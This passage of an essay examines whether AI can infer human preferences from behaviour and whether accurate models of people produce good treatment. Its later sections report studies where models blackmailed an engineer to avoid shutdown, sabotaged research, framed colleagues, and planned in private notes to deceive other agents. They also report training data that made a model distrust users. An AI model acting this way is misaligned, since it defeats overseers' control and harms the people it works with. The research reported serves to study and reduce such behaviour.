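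|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | They prefer to return wallets, but not strongly |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | They care a great deal about returning wallets, but choose erratically |
| −1 | −1.39 | They want to keep wallets and systematically do the opposite |

All three rows predict that 80 percent of wallets go back to their owners, so observing a million more wallets wouldn't help to choose between them.

The last row is absurd as a description of most people, but a negative *β* is possible in principle. People do sometimes act against their own wishes for years, as smokers who want to stop do. We rule it out for wallets by assuming that people usually do what they want more, which is sensible but isn't something we learned from the wallet counts.

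We can learn more from several different choices than from one choice repeated. In the three countries where Cohn and colleagues tried a larger sum, employees reported 46 percent of the wallets without money and 72 percent of those with the larger sum. If reporting and not reporting are the only options, changing a positive *β*, which represents how carefully people choose, can't move a rate from one side of 50 percent to the other. According to this model, the money must have changed what employees wanted, not only how carefully they chose.

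### Wallets glued to the pavement

Even if the machine knows *β*, more than one reward function will fit a person's behaviour. Suppose a woman picks up every wallet she sees on the pavement and returns it. One reward function gives her 10 points for returning a wallet and nothing for anything else. Another gives her 4 points for picking it up, 6 more for returning it, and −4 for keeping it. Under both functions, picking up a wallet and returning it is worth 10 points in total, while picking it up and keeping it is worth 0, as is walking past. The two functions therefore predict the same behaviour, although only the second implies that she enjoys picking up wallets.

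Ng and colleagues described the general pattern, called *potential shaping*, in 1999:

new reward = old reward + *γ* × *Φ*(next situation) − *Φ*(current situation)

Here *Φ* is any score attached to situations, and *γ* is the rate at which the person discounts the future. In the example, *Φ* is 4 when she is holding a wallet and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is 1. She gains four points when she enters that situation and loses them when she leaves it, so her totals don't change. A better algorithm couldn't remove this ambiguity because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from small, finite problems to much more general ones.

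The ambiguity is often harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) argues that a machine doesn't need the one true reward function if all the candidates lead to the same decision. A machine that only has to decide whether to help the woman return wallets can use either function. Skalse and Abate show that if people choose as the noisy-choice model assumes, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks ways of behaving in the same order.

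The two reward functions can stop agreeing when circumstances change. Suppose pranksters start gluing wallets to the pavement. Under the first reward function, the woman gains nothing by tugging at a glued wallet and would soon stop. Under the second, she gets 4 points for each attempt, so a machine using it would predict that she tugs at the same wallet all day. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a similar failure with a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, a version trained to match expert movements failed completely. Another version, whose reward function didn't depend on how the healthy body moved, learned to crawl.

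More data can help, provided it comes from a different setting. Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that watching somebody in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward function up to a constant. Watching the woman for a week in which the wallets were glued down would show whether she likes picking them up. But the proof assumes that the machine already knows how she acts on her wants.

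### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They suppose that the machine has perfect knowledge of a person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so it would learn nothing more by watching. The machine has to explain the policy as the product of a hidden reward function and a hidden planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and blunders.

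Take a man who returns every wallet he finds. At least five explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants roughly what his friends think he wants, and he pursues it with ordinary human competence.
- He wants the exact opposite of all that, and his planner reliably works against him.
- He wants nothing at all, and his planner produces his behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- He gets a point for every act he actually performs, and his planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
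- He loses a point for every act he actually performs, and his planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Unlike the first explanation, the fourth leaves no room for mistakes, so it implies that if the man drops his keys down a drain, he wanted to drop them.

The third explanation is enough to prove that any reward function fits any behaviour. A planner that ignores rewards will produce the man's behaviour whether the reward function is zero, a love of humanity or a love of arson. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it has serious consequences for a machine meant to help people. They use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about the machine's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best possible policy. Whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

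Scientists face this sort of problem constantly, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph. They usually choose the simplest curve, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for inferring preferences. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

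First, the silly explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Running the planner on the reward function produces the man's behaviour, so a short program for the pair would also give a short program for the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanation in which he wants nothing is close to this minimum because it is just a program for his behaviour and a reward of zero. The two in which he gains or loses a point for every act need only a few extra lines.

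Second, the explanation his friends would give is probably more complicated, because it has to separate what he wants from what he gets wrong. A correct account of a person has to include many details, such as the size of each bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people differ over which choice is rational in some well-known gambling puzzles.

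Armstrong and Mindermann prove only the first part, and their proof depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the friends' explanation is a single character, so they have to assume a "reasonable" language. The second part is a conjecture, and it would be hard to prove because a "reasonable" explanation here means one that agrees with human judgements of rationality, and nobody has a formula for those.

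The fully reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner, turn any pair into its opposite, so the two pairs are almost equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a man who wishes his neighbours well from one who wishes them harm and fails every time. I think this is the most damaging part of the result for the fourth premise, which is supposed to show that people who behave well mean well.

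Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the silly explanations still scored well. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. That would rule out the standard silly pairs, but not a new pair that combines one silly explanation for half of all situations with another for the rest.

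Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as behaving sensibly. They compare this to Hume's point about "is" and "ought", because in both cases the extra premise can't come from observation.

### How people manage it

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this seemingly strong objection by arguing that the theorem applies to people too. If people succeed, they must be using shared assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

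One example is a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, having judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

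An onlooker could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But inferring her preferences from this requires assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows, and that assumption is normative. The onlooker could also look at how she decides, since one version of Alice calculates from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. For a computer program, this means reading the code and trusting that its labels mean what they seem to, while for a person it would mean finding the same information in a brain.

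Text gives a machine more evidence, because people say what they want and apologise for what they didn't mean to do. The theorem still formally applies, since speech is behaviour too, and a man whose planner reverses everything would also say the reverse of what he wants. But developers could give a machine the modest assumption that people mostly mean what they say about their own wants, without first solving the whole problem. The theorem shows that some of what a machine needs has to come from outside the record, not that the machine would misjudge people.

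### Assumptions that are nearly right

The noisy-choice model assumes that people are roughly rational, with some random error, but people's errors aren't random. If a man means to write a thank-you letter every evening for a year and never does, the model would infer that he dislikes writing letters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise alone can't account for the ways people fall short of rationality, and that a better model would also include their reasons for acting.

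Skalse and Abate found that very small differences between real behaviour and an assumed model of it can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. They derived exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the model before the error exceeds a given amount.

Suppose, for example, that 51 percent of people decide to return a wallet, but 4 percent of those lose the owner's address, so only about 49 percent of wallets come back. A machine whose model leaves out lost addresses will conclude that people slightly prefer to keep wallets. If *β* is 1, this error hardly matters, because the true difference in reward is only 0.04. If *β* is 0.01, the true difference is 4 points in favour of returning wallets, and the machine infers about 4 points in favour of keeping them. Nobody can tell from the record of returned wallets which value of *β* is right.

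Another approach learns the planner from data as well. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) started with a planner close to the noisy-choice model and let it adapt to people's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this work promising. The approach is consistent with their theorem because its starting point is an assumption about people.

Researchers can also assume they know what people want and infer what they believe from their choices. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They could safely assume that players want to win the game, so they used the serves to infer what players believed about their chances. The players served less well than they could have, which the team attributes to mistaken beliefs. The method works because the rules of tennis define winning, whereas researchers have no such definition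 of what someone who finds a wallet is trying to achieve.

Recent theory has clarified the limits but not removed them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the range of actions that remain possible when an observer is unsure both what an agent wants and how it thinks the world works. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers people who respond to each other's choices, but still relies on some of them choosing almost optimally. Rawat and Rust conclude that strong prior assumptions remain necessary, and that relatively little work has been done on inferring what people want when they are only partly rational.

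### Three ways to help

Another problem with the noisy-choice model concerns base rates. The model gives every option its own share of the probability, so the number of options affects the preferences inferred from a choice.

Suppose the finder of a wallet can email the owner, take it to the police, leave it with a shopkeeper, or keep it. Three of these options help the owner and one doesn't. A person who doesn't care what happens to the wallet will choose each option a quarter of the time, and so will help 75 percent of the time. In general:

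odds of helping = (ways to help / ways to refuse) × exp(*β* × difference)

If 80 percent of people help, the odds are 4, and dividing by 3 leaves 1.33. The natural logarithm of 1.33 is about 0.29, so when *β* is 1 the inferred preference for helping is only 0.29, compared with 1.39 when there was one way to help. If 70 percent helped, the same calculation would give −0.25, so the machine would infer a slight preference for keeping wallets even though most people return them.

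This formula has the same form as the rule for biased records, which multiplies the true odds by the ratio of recording rates. Here the record is perfect, but the machine still needs a ratio that the record doesn't contain. People can also refuse in several ways, such as keeping everything, taking the cash and throwing away the rest, or walking past. With three ways to refuse, the estimate returns to 1.39. Somebody has to decide how to count the options, including whether emailing from a phone and emailing from a laptop are two options or one.

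The machine may also assume that people had options they never had. If it assumes a shop assistant could have emailed the owner, when she had no computer, it will treat her silence as a choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied mistakes of this kind, and Skalse and Abate describe the effects as catastrophic in some cases.

The economist Gérard Debreu noticed the basic problem in 1960. In a version of his example, a listener offered a Debussy recording and a Beethoven recording picks the Debussy 60 percent of the time. If the shop adds an equally good recording of the same Beethoven symphony with a different conductor, the model predicts that he will pick the Debussy only 43 percent of the time, even though the new recording gives him little reason to like Debussy less.

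Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, developed a correction for robots, which have to choose among countless nearly identical movements. They divide each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

probability of an option ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity

If the three ways to help are identical, each has a total similarity of 3 and counts as a third of an option, so together they count as one. If each is half similar to the other two, its total is 2 and it counts as half an option, so together they count as one and a half. The table shows what an 80 percent rate of helping would then imply, with *β* at 1 and one way to refuse.

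| Similarity between the ways to help | Helping with no preference | Preference implied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 75% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.98 |
| 1 (identical) | 50% | 1.39 |

Bobu and colleagues tested the correction on people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group could go left or right by equally short routes, and 47.5 percent went left. A second group had two more routes on the right, also equally short. The standard model predicted that only 23 percent of this group would go left, while the corrected model predicted 47.5 percent. The actual figure was 41 percent, much closer to the corrected prediction. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the choice was very simple.

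To apply the correction, somebody also has to say which options are similar. Emailing the owner and walking to the police station are similar to a finder who is thinking about honesty, but very different to one who is thinking about her lunch break. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, each model recovered the true rewards better when the simulated people chose in the way it assumed. The choice between the models therefore depends on how people see their options and can't be made mathematically.

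### One reward function for everybody

So far the machine has fitted one reward function to all the finders at once. Bobu and colleagues found a problem with this when they asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. When the robot learned from one person and compared the movement with only a small sample of alternatives, the correction generally made its conclusions more consistent. When it pooled all 12 people to learn what the average user wanted, the correction made them less consistent. They suggest this is because unusual movements in a pool dominate the standard model's conclusions. The standard model can then be consistent because it keeps following the same few people, and it may still be wrong about the rest.

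There may be no one who behaves like the average user. If 80 percent of wallets come back, each person might return 80 percent of the wallets they find, or 80 percent of people might return every wallet and the rest none. Rawat and Rust explain that computer scientists and economists interpret the same formula differently. Computer scientists usually treat the randomness as part of how a person chooses, while economists attribute it to things the person knows but the observer can't see, which can differ from person to person.

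If people return 80 percent of the wallets they find, a record without names can't show whether everyone has an 80 percent chance of returning each wallet, or whether 80 percent of people always return them and the rest never do. A machine has to follow individuals to tell the difference. Among people who find ten wallets, about 11 percent would return all ten in the first case, and almost nobody would keep all ten. In the second case, 80 percent would return all ten and 20 percent would keep them all.

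Pooling can even get the majority's preference backwards. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that fitting one reward function to pairwise comparisons from people with different aims ranks the options by total wins. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would rather email the owner than go to the police, and would rather do either than leave the wallet where it is. The other 40 dislike contacting strangers, so they would rather go to the police than leave the wallet, and would rather leave it than email. If everybody compares every pair, going to the police wins 140 comparisons and emailing wins 120. The best-fitting reward function therefore ranks going to the police first and predicts that only 42 percent of people would rather email than go to the police, when 60 percent would.

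A model that fits one reward function to everyone can entirely miss a very small group with different aims. In the town with 200 assaults a year, suppose that twenty people commit all of them, ten each. One interaction in 365,000 is an assault, so a single reward function with *β* at 1 gives every resident a preference of 12.8 points for not assaulting anybody. The model therefore treats assaults as rare slips by peaceful people. It predicts that about 196 residents will commit one assault in a year and two residents will commit two. This gives the right total but is wrong about nearly everyone, and the model would treat each of the twenty as no more likely than anyone else to commit another assault.

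Researchers can instead fit several reward functions and use the data to sort people into groups, as Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues did in 2011. If the records identified who did what, ten assaults by one man would stand out. But the method needs repeated acts by the same person. If twenty residents would each commit one terrible crime in a lifetime, given the opportunity, their records until then could look the same as everyone else's.

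## Whether an accurate picture of people leads to good treatment of them

Suppose a machine has overcome every obstacle discussed so far. It knows that 80 percent of people return the wallets they find and 20 percent keep them, and it knows what each person wanted. The fifth premise is that this machine will act well. Whether it does depends on how it uses what it knows.

A machine that learned from human behaviour could copy people, returning four lost wallets in five and keeping the fifth. It could predict them, estimating whether a particular finder will write to the owner. It could serve their preferences by returning the wallet to an owner who wants it. Or it could care about the owner, and return the wallet even if nobody had asked it to and nobody would find out. Serving and caring are hard to tell apart until supervision stops. A hired nurse who dislikes her patient may serve him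 as well as his daughter would, as long as somebody pays and supervises her.

### Copying

Someone who has 20 interactions a day and does something harmful in one of every 100,000 does harm about once in 14 years. Most of us would call that person decent. A machine that copied this person exactly and had a billion interactions a day would commit 10,000 harmful acts a day.

The machine is no worse than a person per interaction. If it only replaced a billion interactions between people, the amount of harm in the world wouldn't change. But ten thousand people who lose their tempers on the same day do so for thousands of unrelated reasons, while copies of one machine share whatever causes the lapse. Anyone who finds a request that causes a lapse can send it a million times.

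A more selective machine could do only what most people do in each situation. It would then avoid nearly all rare harmful acts, but it would also never do anything unusually good. In the street fights that Philpot and colleagues watched, only 23 percent of bystanders did anything that counted as help, so this machine would never help. It would also take bribes in a town where most officials do.

### Predicting

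Someone can predict people well and still treat them badly, as a con artist does when he lives off other people's honesty. A machine might do the same without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media algorithms, which typically choose what people see to get as many clicks as possible. An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what a man likes, but also by changing him so that his clicks are easier to predict. Suppose he clicks on four in ten of the varied items in his feed, but would click on seven in ten angry political ones once he had got used to them. The algorithm gains by getting him used to them. Its picture of him becomes more accurate, but he is probably worse off.

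How often this happens is uncertain. The article suggests that it may contribute to polarisation and extremism. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, they detected no effect on polarisation. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of several years.

Knowledge of people's mistakes is especially easy to abuse. If thinking about a high number makes people willing to pay more for chocolate, a shop that knows this can show them a high number first instead of offering better chocolate.

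### Serving

Russell's machine serves people's preferences, so it need not copy their conduct. A detective can understand why burglars steal without becoming a burglar. Likewise, as a participant in the online discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* points out, learning that people do something doesn't make a machine inclined to do it.

Russell also rejects the idea that the machine needs a moral code. Critics ask whose values he would put in, and Gardels's article *Human-Compatible AI*, in the magazine Noema, quotes his reply that he wouldn't put in any. The machine would instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and would treat its predictions as uncertain. It might need billions of models of individual preferences, which Russell thinks is feasible because Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles.

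This answers the worry about copying, but a machine that serves a cruel man's preferences will do cruel things on his behalf. In *Human Compatible*, Russell analyses the problem with a simple formula for how satisfied one person, Alice, is when another person, Bob, is affected:

Alice's satisfaction = Alice's well-being + *c* × Bob's well-being

The caring factor, *c*, is positive if Alice is glad when Bob does well, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if she enjoys his misfortunes.

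Suppose that Alice's caring factor *c* towards Bob is −0.5, and that a certain act would lower Bob's well-being by 10 points. Alice would gain 5 points from it. A machine that adds up everybody's satisfaction would not help her, because the total would fall by 5. If three people felt as Alice does, they would gain 15 points between them, and the machine would hurt Bob. In a crowd of a thousand, a caring factor of only −0.002 would be enough, since the crowd would gain 20 points.

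Russell's remedy comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that goodwill towards one person never obliges anybody to help him hurt another. The machine would treat negative caring factors as zero, so only Bob's loss of 10 points would count, however many people wanted him to suffer. Russell similarly told Gardels that if a man's faith requires him to kill you, your right to life always outweighs his belief.

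The rule is sensible, but the machine wouldn't learn it by watching people. It is a value that somebody would have to put in, even if nearly everyone shares it, and Russell says that putting in values is the mistake to avoid. The machine would also have to recognise spite, and choices alone often don't show the motive. A mother who wants her son's murderer in prison wants somebody to be worse off, and so does a man who envies his neighbour's car. Russell points out that envy and pride affect the formula in the same way as malice. A machine that ignored all three would ignore a good deal of what people want.

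Russell can reply that he is mainly trying to prevent a catastrophe. In his view, machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without endangering humanity.

### Caring

Russell's proposal assumes that designers can give a machine the objective of serving people. Nobody knows how to do this directly with a language model. Developers train it until it behaves well and hope that it has acquired suitable goals.

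Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect an advanced AI to understand very well what people want and not to care. One contributor to *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* similarly argues that a hostile system would almost certainly learn human values too, but only in order to plan around them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many surviving children but produced people who understand this and still use contraception.

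The same argument applies to kindness. Kindness probably helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for keeping promises can also do that, even in someone who isn't kind. Training that rewards helpful behaviour can't easily distinguish a kind system from one that has learned that helpfulness is rewarded. A system that was kind to the people it talked to but indifferent to everyone else might also notice the inconsistency and resolve it by becoming indifferent to them all.

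People too can know what is right without caring about it. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to a small group of psychopathic offenders and found that their judgements of right and wrong were much like other people's.

The best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a language model learns in pretraining to write in the voices of a huge number of human characters, rather than starting as a stranger with its own goals who then studies people. According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", post-training then mostly picks out one of these characters to be the assistant. In human writing, a character who explains carefully why a lie would hurt somebody usually minds hurting people. If both claims are right, training only has to select a kind character from the many that the model can already imitate, whereas evolution had to create kindness from nothing.

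*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives this answer some support. In invented situations where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a colleague, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. Since training on advice about other people's dilemmas changed what the model did in its own, it had probably learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

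The same work shows why a good score isn't proof of caring. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, says that the company's checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. A persona that has only learned how a caring assistant talks would pass many of the same tests as one that cares.

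### One suspicious request

Even a machine that means well needs an accurate picture of people to judge a particular person fairly. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how to get into a locked phone, and that users who mean harm are 20 times as likely to ask this as users who don't. Bayes' rule gives the odds that this user means harm:

odds after the request = odds before the request × 20

Suppose a request multiplies the odds that a user means harm by 20. If one user in 1,000 means harm, the odds before the request are 1 to 999. Afterwards they are 20 to 999, a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2 percent. If half of all users mean harm, the same reasoning about the same request takes the odds from even to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

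Suppose that, among 100,000 users, 60 percent of those who mean harm ask the question, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

| | 1 in 1,000 means harm | Half mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful users who ask | 60 | 30,000 |
| Other users who ask | 2,997 | 1,500 |
| Share of askers who mean harm | 2% | 95% |

People often focus on the evidence about a particular case and ignore how common the condition was to begin with, a mistake called *base-rate neglect*. Ward Casscells and colleagues (1978) asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result to 5 percent of healthy people. If the test catches every case, a positive result is 20 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, but healthy people outnumber sick people 999 to one, so the chance that someone who tests positive is sick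 is about 2 percent. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95 percent.

A machine could avoid base-rate neglect and still arrive at 95 percent, if it had learned the wrong base rate. Reporting bias makes that a real possibility. AI companies publish reports on fraudsters who use their products, and journalists write about the worst of them. Hardly anyone writes about the widow who wanted the photographs on her husband's phone. (Current models don't seem to be especially suspicious so far, and in the whistleblower stories they were more charitable than people.)

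Even with an accurate base rate, the machine has to weigh the good its help would do against the harm. If 2 percent of the people making a request mean harm, and helping an honest user does one unit of good, the machine should refuse only when helping a harmful user would do more than about 50 units of damage. Helping someone unlock a phone probably falls below that threshold, and giving out a recipe for nerve gas is far above it.

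The machine should also update its estimate of the user's intent as it learns more. Suppose it starts with a one in 1,000 probability that the user is harmful, then sees two independent signs of ill intent, each 20 times as likely to appear if the user is harmful as if the user is harmless. The probability rises to 29 percent, and a third such sign raises it to 89 percent. Evidence of good intent should lower it in the same way.

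### Teaching a model to distrust its users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed what a model believed about its users and measured how its behaviour changed. (This is a different Kumar from the one who studied Reddit.) They drew on reports by OpenAI and Anthropic to collect 1,625 ordinary uses of AI, such as researchers reviewing the literature in their field. A language model then wrote four sets of training documents about these uses, each with 12,358 documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. The sets described the same tasks and settings but gave the users different motives.

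| Set | Why the researchers do it |
|---|---|
| Prosocial | To make findings accessible to others |
| Task-focused | To get the review done |
| Self-advancing | To build expertise and a career |
| Antisocial | To leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders |

The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each set, and repeated the training three times. The copies' answers reflected the documents they were trained on. After antisocial training, the model endorsed the claim that users mainly want to exploit others 98 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the original. Its score for trust in people in general also fell from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, though the documents were only about people who use AI.

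The team then showed the models requests written with benign, ambiguous or malicious intent. The antisocial model attributed bad intent to 78 percent of the benign requests and 99 percent of the ambiguous ones. No other model did so for more than 2 percent of the benign requests or 23 percent of the ambiguous ones. If we treat these percentages as the results of Bayes' rule, antisocial training multiplied the prior odds of bad intent by at least 170.

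In another version, each request followed five earlier ones from the same imaginary user. For ambiguous requests, the other trained models were 26 to 29 percentage points more suspicious after an exploitative history than after a kind one. The antisocial model's suspicion didn't change. It was already so high that an exploitative history could hardly have raised it, but a kind history could have lowered it.

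The antisocial model gave less help than the original with benign requests (0.79 compared with 0.87 on the team's scale) and much more with malicious ones (0.27 compared with 0.03), so its suspicion of people didn't make it more careful. It seems to have become more like the people it had read about as well as more wary of them. A model could in principle understand bad conduct without copying it, but this training didn't separate the two.

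The models also played the Trust Game as the player who decides how much of $10 to send. When the other player had a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the antisocial model sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device, so reluctance to risk money evidently doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The prosocial model sent the exploitative person $4.30, which looks gullible. Oddly, it sent nothing when the record showed only three such exchanges.

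Trust does not explain all of the results. With no record to go on, the antisocial model sent a stranger $3.47 and the original sent $1.54, even though the antisocial model expected less back. Some of the change in behaviour must therefore come from the extra training itself, so comparisons between the trained models are more informative than comparisons with the original.

In the last main experiment, five AI agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so the group could catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Five copies of the original model kept fish in the lake for a year in all five runs. When the team replaced one of the five with the antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and the average group lasted 3.7 months. The newcomer caught 23 tons in the first month, and in every run it planned in its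 private notes to mislead the others. In one run it chose 12 tons because an excess that small could pass for a mistake, then apologised for it as unintentional. With a prosocial newcomer, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. But when all five agents were prosocial, only 6 of 15 groups did, which was worse than the original model.

A small amount of text changed the model's beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training tokens and ordinary web text the rest, the model endorsed the antisocial claim 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone. That 1 percent was only about 130 different documents, each used about three times. However, this was a short course of extra training on a finished model. One percent of the pretraining data would be vastly more text, and its effect might be different.

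Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and most of the main results held. Each copy endorsed its own set's claim every time in the two main question formats, and the prosocial copy sent a stranger $3.40 compared with the antisocial copy's $1.10. There were several differences:

- The antisocial OLMo expected slightly more money back than the prosocial one ($13.20 compared with $12.60), where the antisocial Qwen had expected less.
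- With an exploitative record, the antisocial OLMo also sent more to a device than to a person, but the prosocial OLMo sent the device more still. With Qwen, the antisocial copy had sent the device more.
- The original OLMo kept the lake going for a year in only three of five runs, and no group of five prosocial copies managed it. One antisocial newcomer still ruined every group, while 7 of 15 groups with a prosocial newcomer lasted.

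The team reports no OLMo result for the intent behind benign requests, so the 78 percent figure comes from copies of a single model. A related pattern did appear in OLMo, though. When the antisocial OLMo described its users in its own words, 40 percent of the descriptions used terms for manipulation or deception, compared with 7 percent or less for the others.

These experiments show that a model's picture of people can affect how it treats them. They don't test whether an accurate picture produces good treatment, because each of the four sets deliberately exaggerated one motive. Kumar and colleagues say that the real mixture of motives is difficult to estimate. The experiments also involved no real users.

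### Stories about evil machines

There is a better-known claim that training text shapes a model's conduct, but it concerns text about AI. In Anthropic's blackmail simulations, which Sornette and colleagues tried to explain, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer up to 96 percent of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

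Kutasov and colleagues explain that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and didn't prepare it to act on its own with access to somebody's email. They think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, probably having learned this from science fiction. In one of their tests, the model behaved better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. They then trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

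This shows that good stories help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* offered another explanation. Fictional AIs resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal, and a real AI could work that out without reading about it. The article quotes Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who thinks the mechanism is probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

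Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training small models from scratch on different text. They then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. Some scenarios came from articles and others from textbooks. The team had generated training documents about situations similar to those in the article scenarios, but not the textbook ones.

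| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly matters, but the evidence that stories about evil machines in particular do harm is weaker. Adding such stories raised the rate by only six percentage points, and not at all in the textbook scenarios. The filter that lowered the rate removed most text about AI of any kind, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing stories about evil machines. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already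 seen plenty of it. They had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

Anthropic says its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anybody in the original test. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models that act on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

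None of this research is about whether a model thinks well of people. The fifth premise overlooks that a machine that learns from human writing also learns what humans expect of machines. Such a model could know exactly how honest and kind people are and still behave like a fictional villain, because it had learned that machines behave that way.

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by training Qwen on documents about misaligned AI from the Tice study. This copy's opinion of users hardly changed, and it endorsed the antisocial claim only 8 percent of the time. As a newcomer at the lake, it rarely planned to mislead anyone, and 5 of 15 groups lasted the year. But the documents may have had little effect on Qwen. The copy scored 85 out of 100 on a general test of how well aligned its answers were, close to the original model's 84, while the antisocial copy scored 23.
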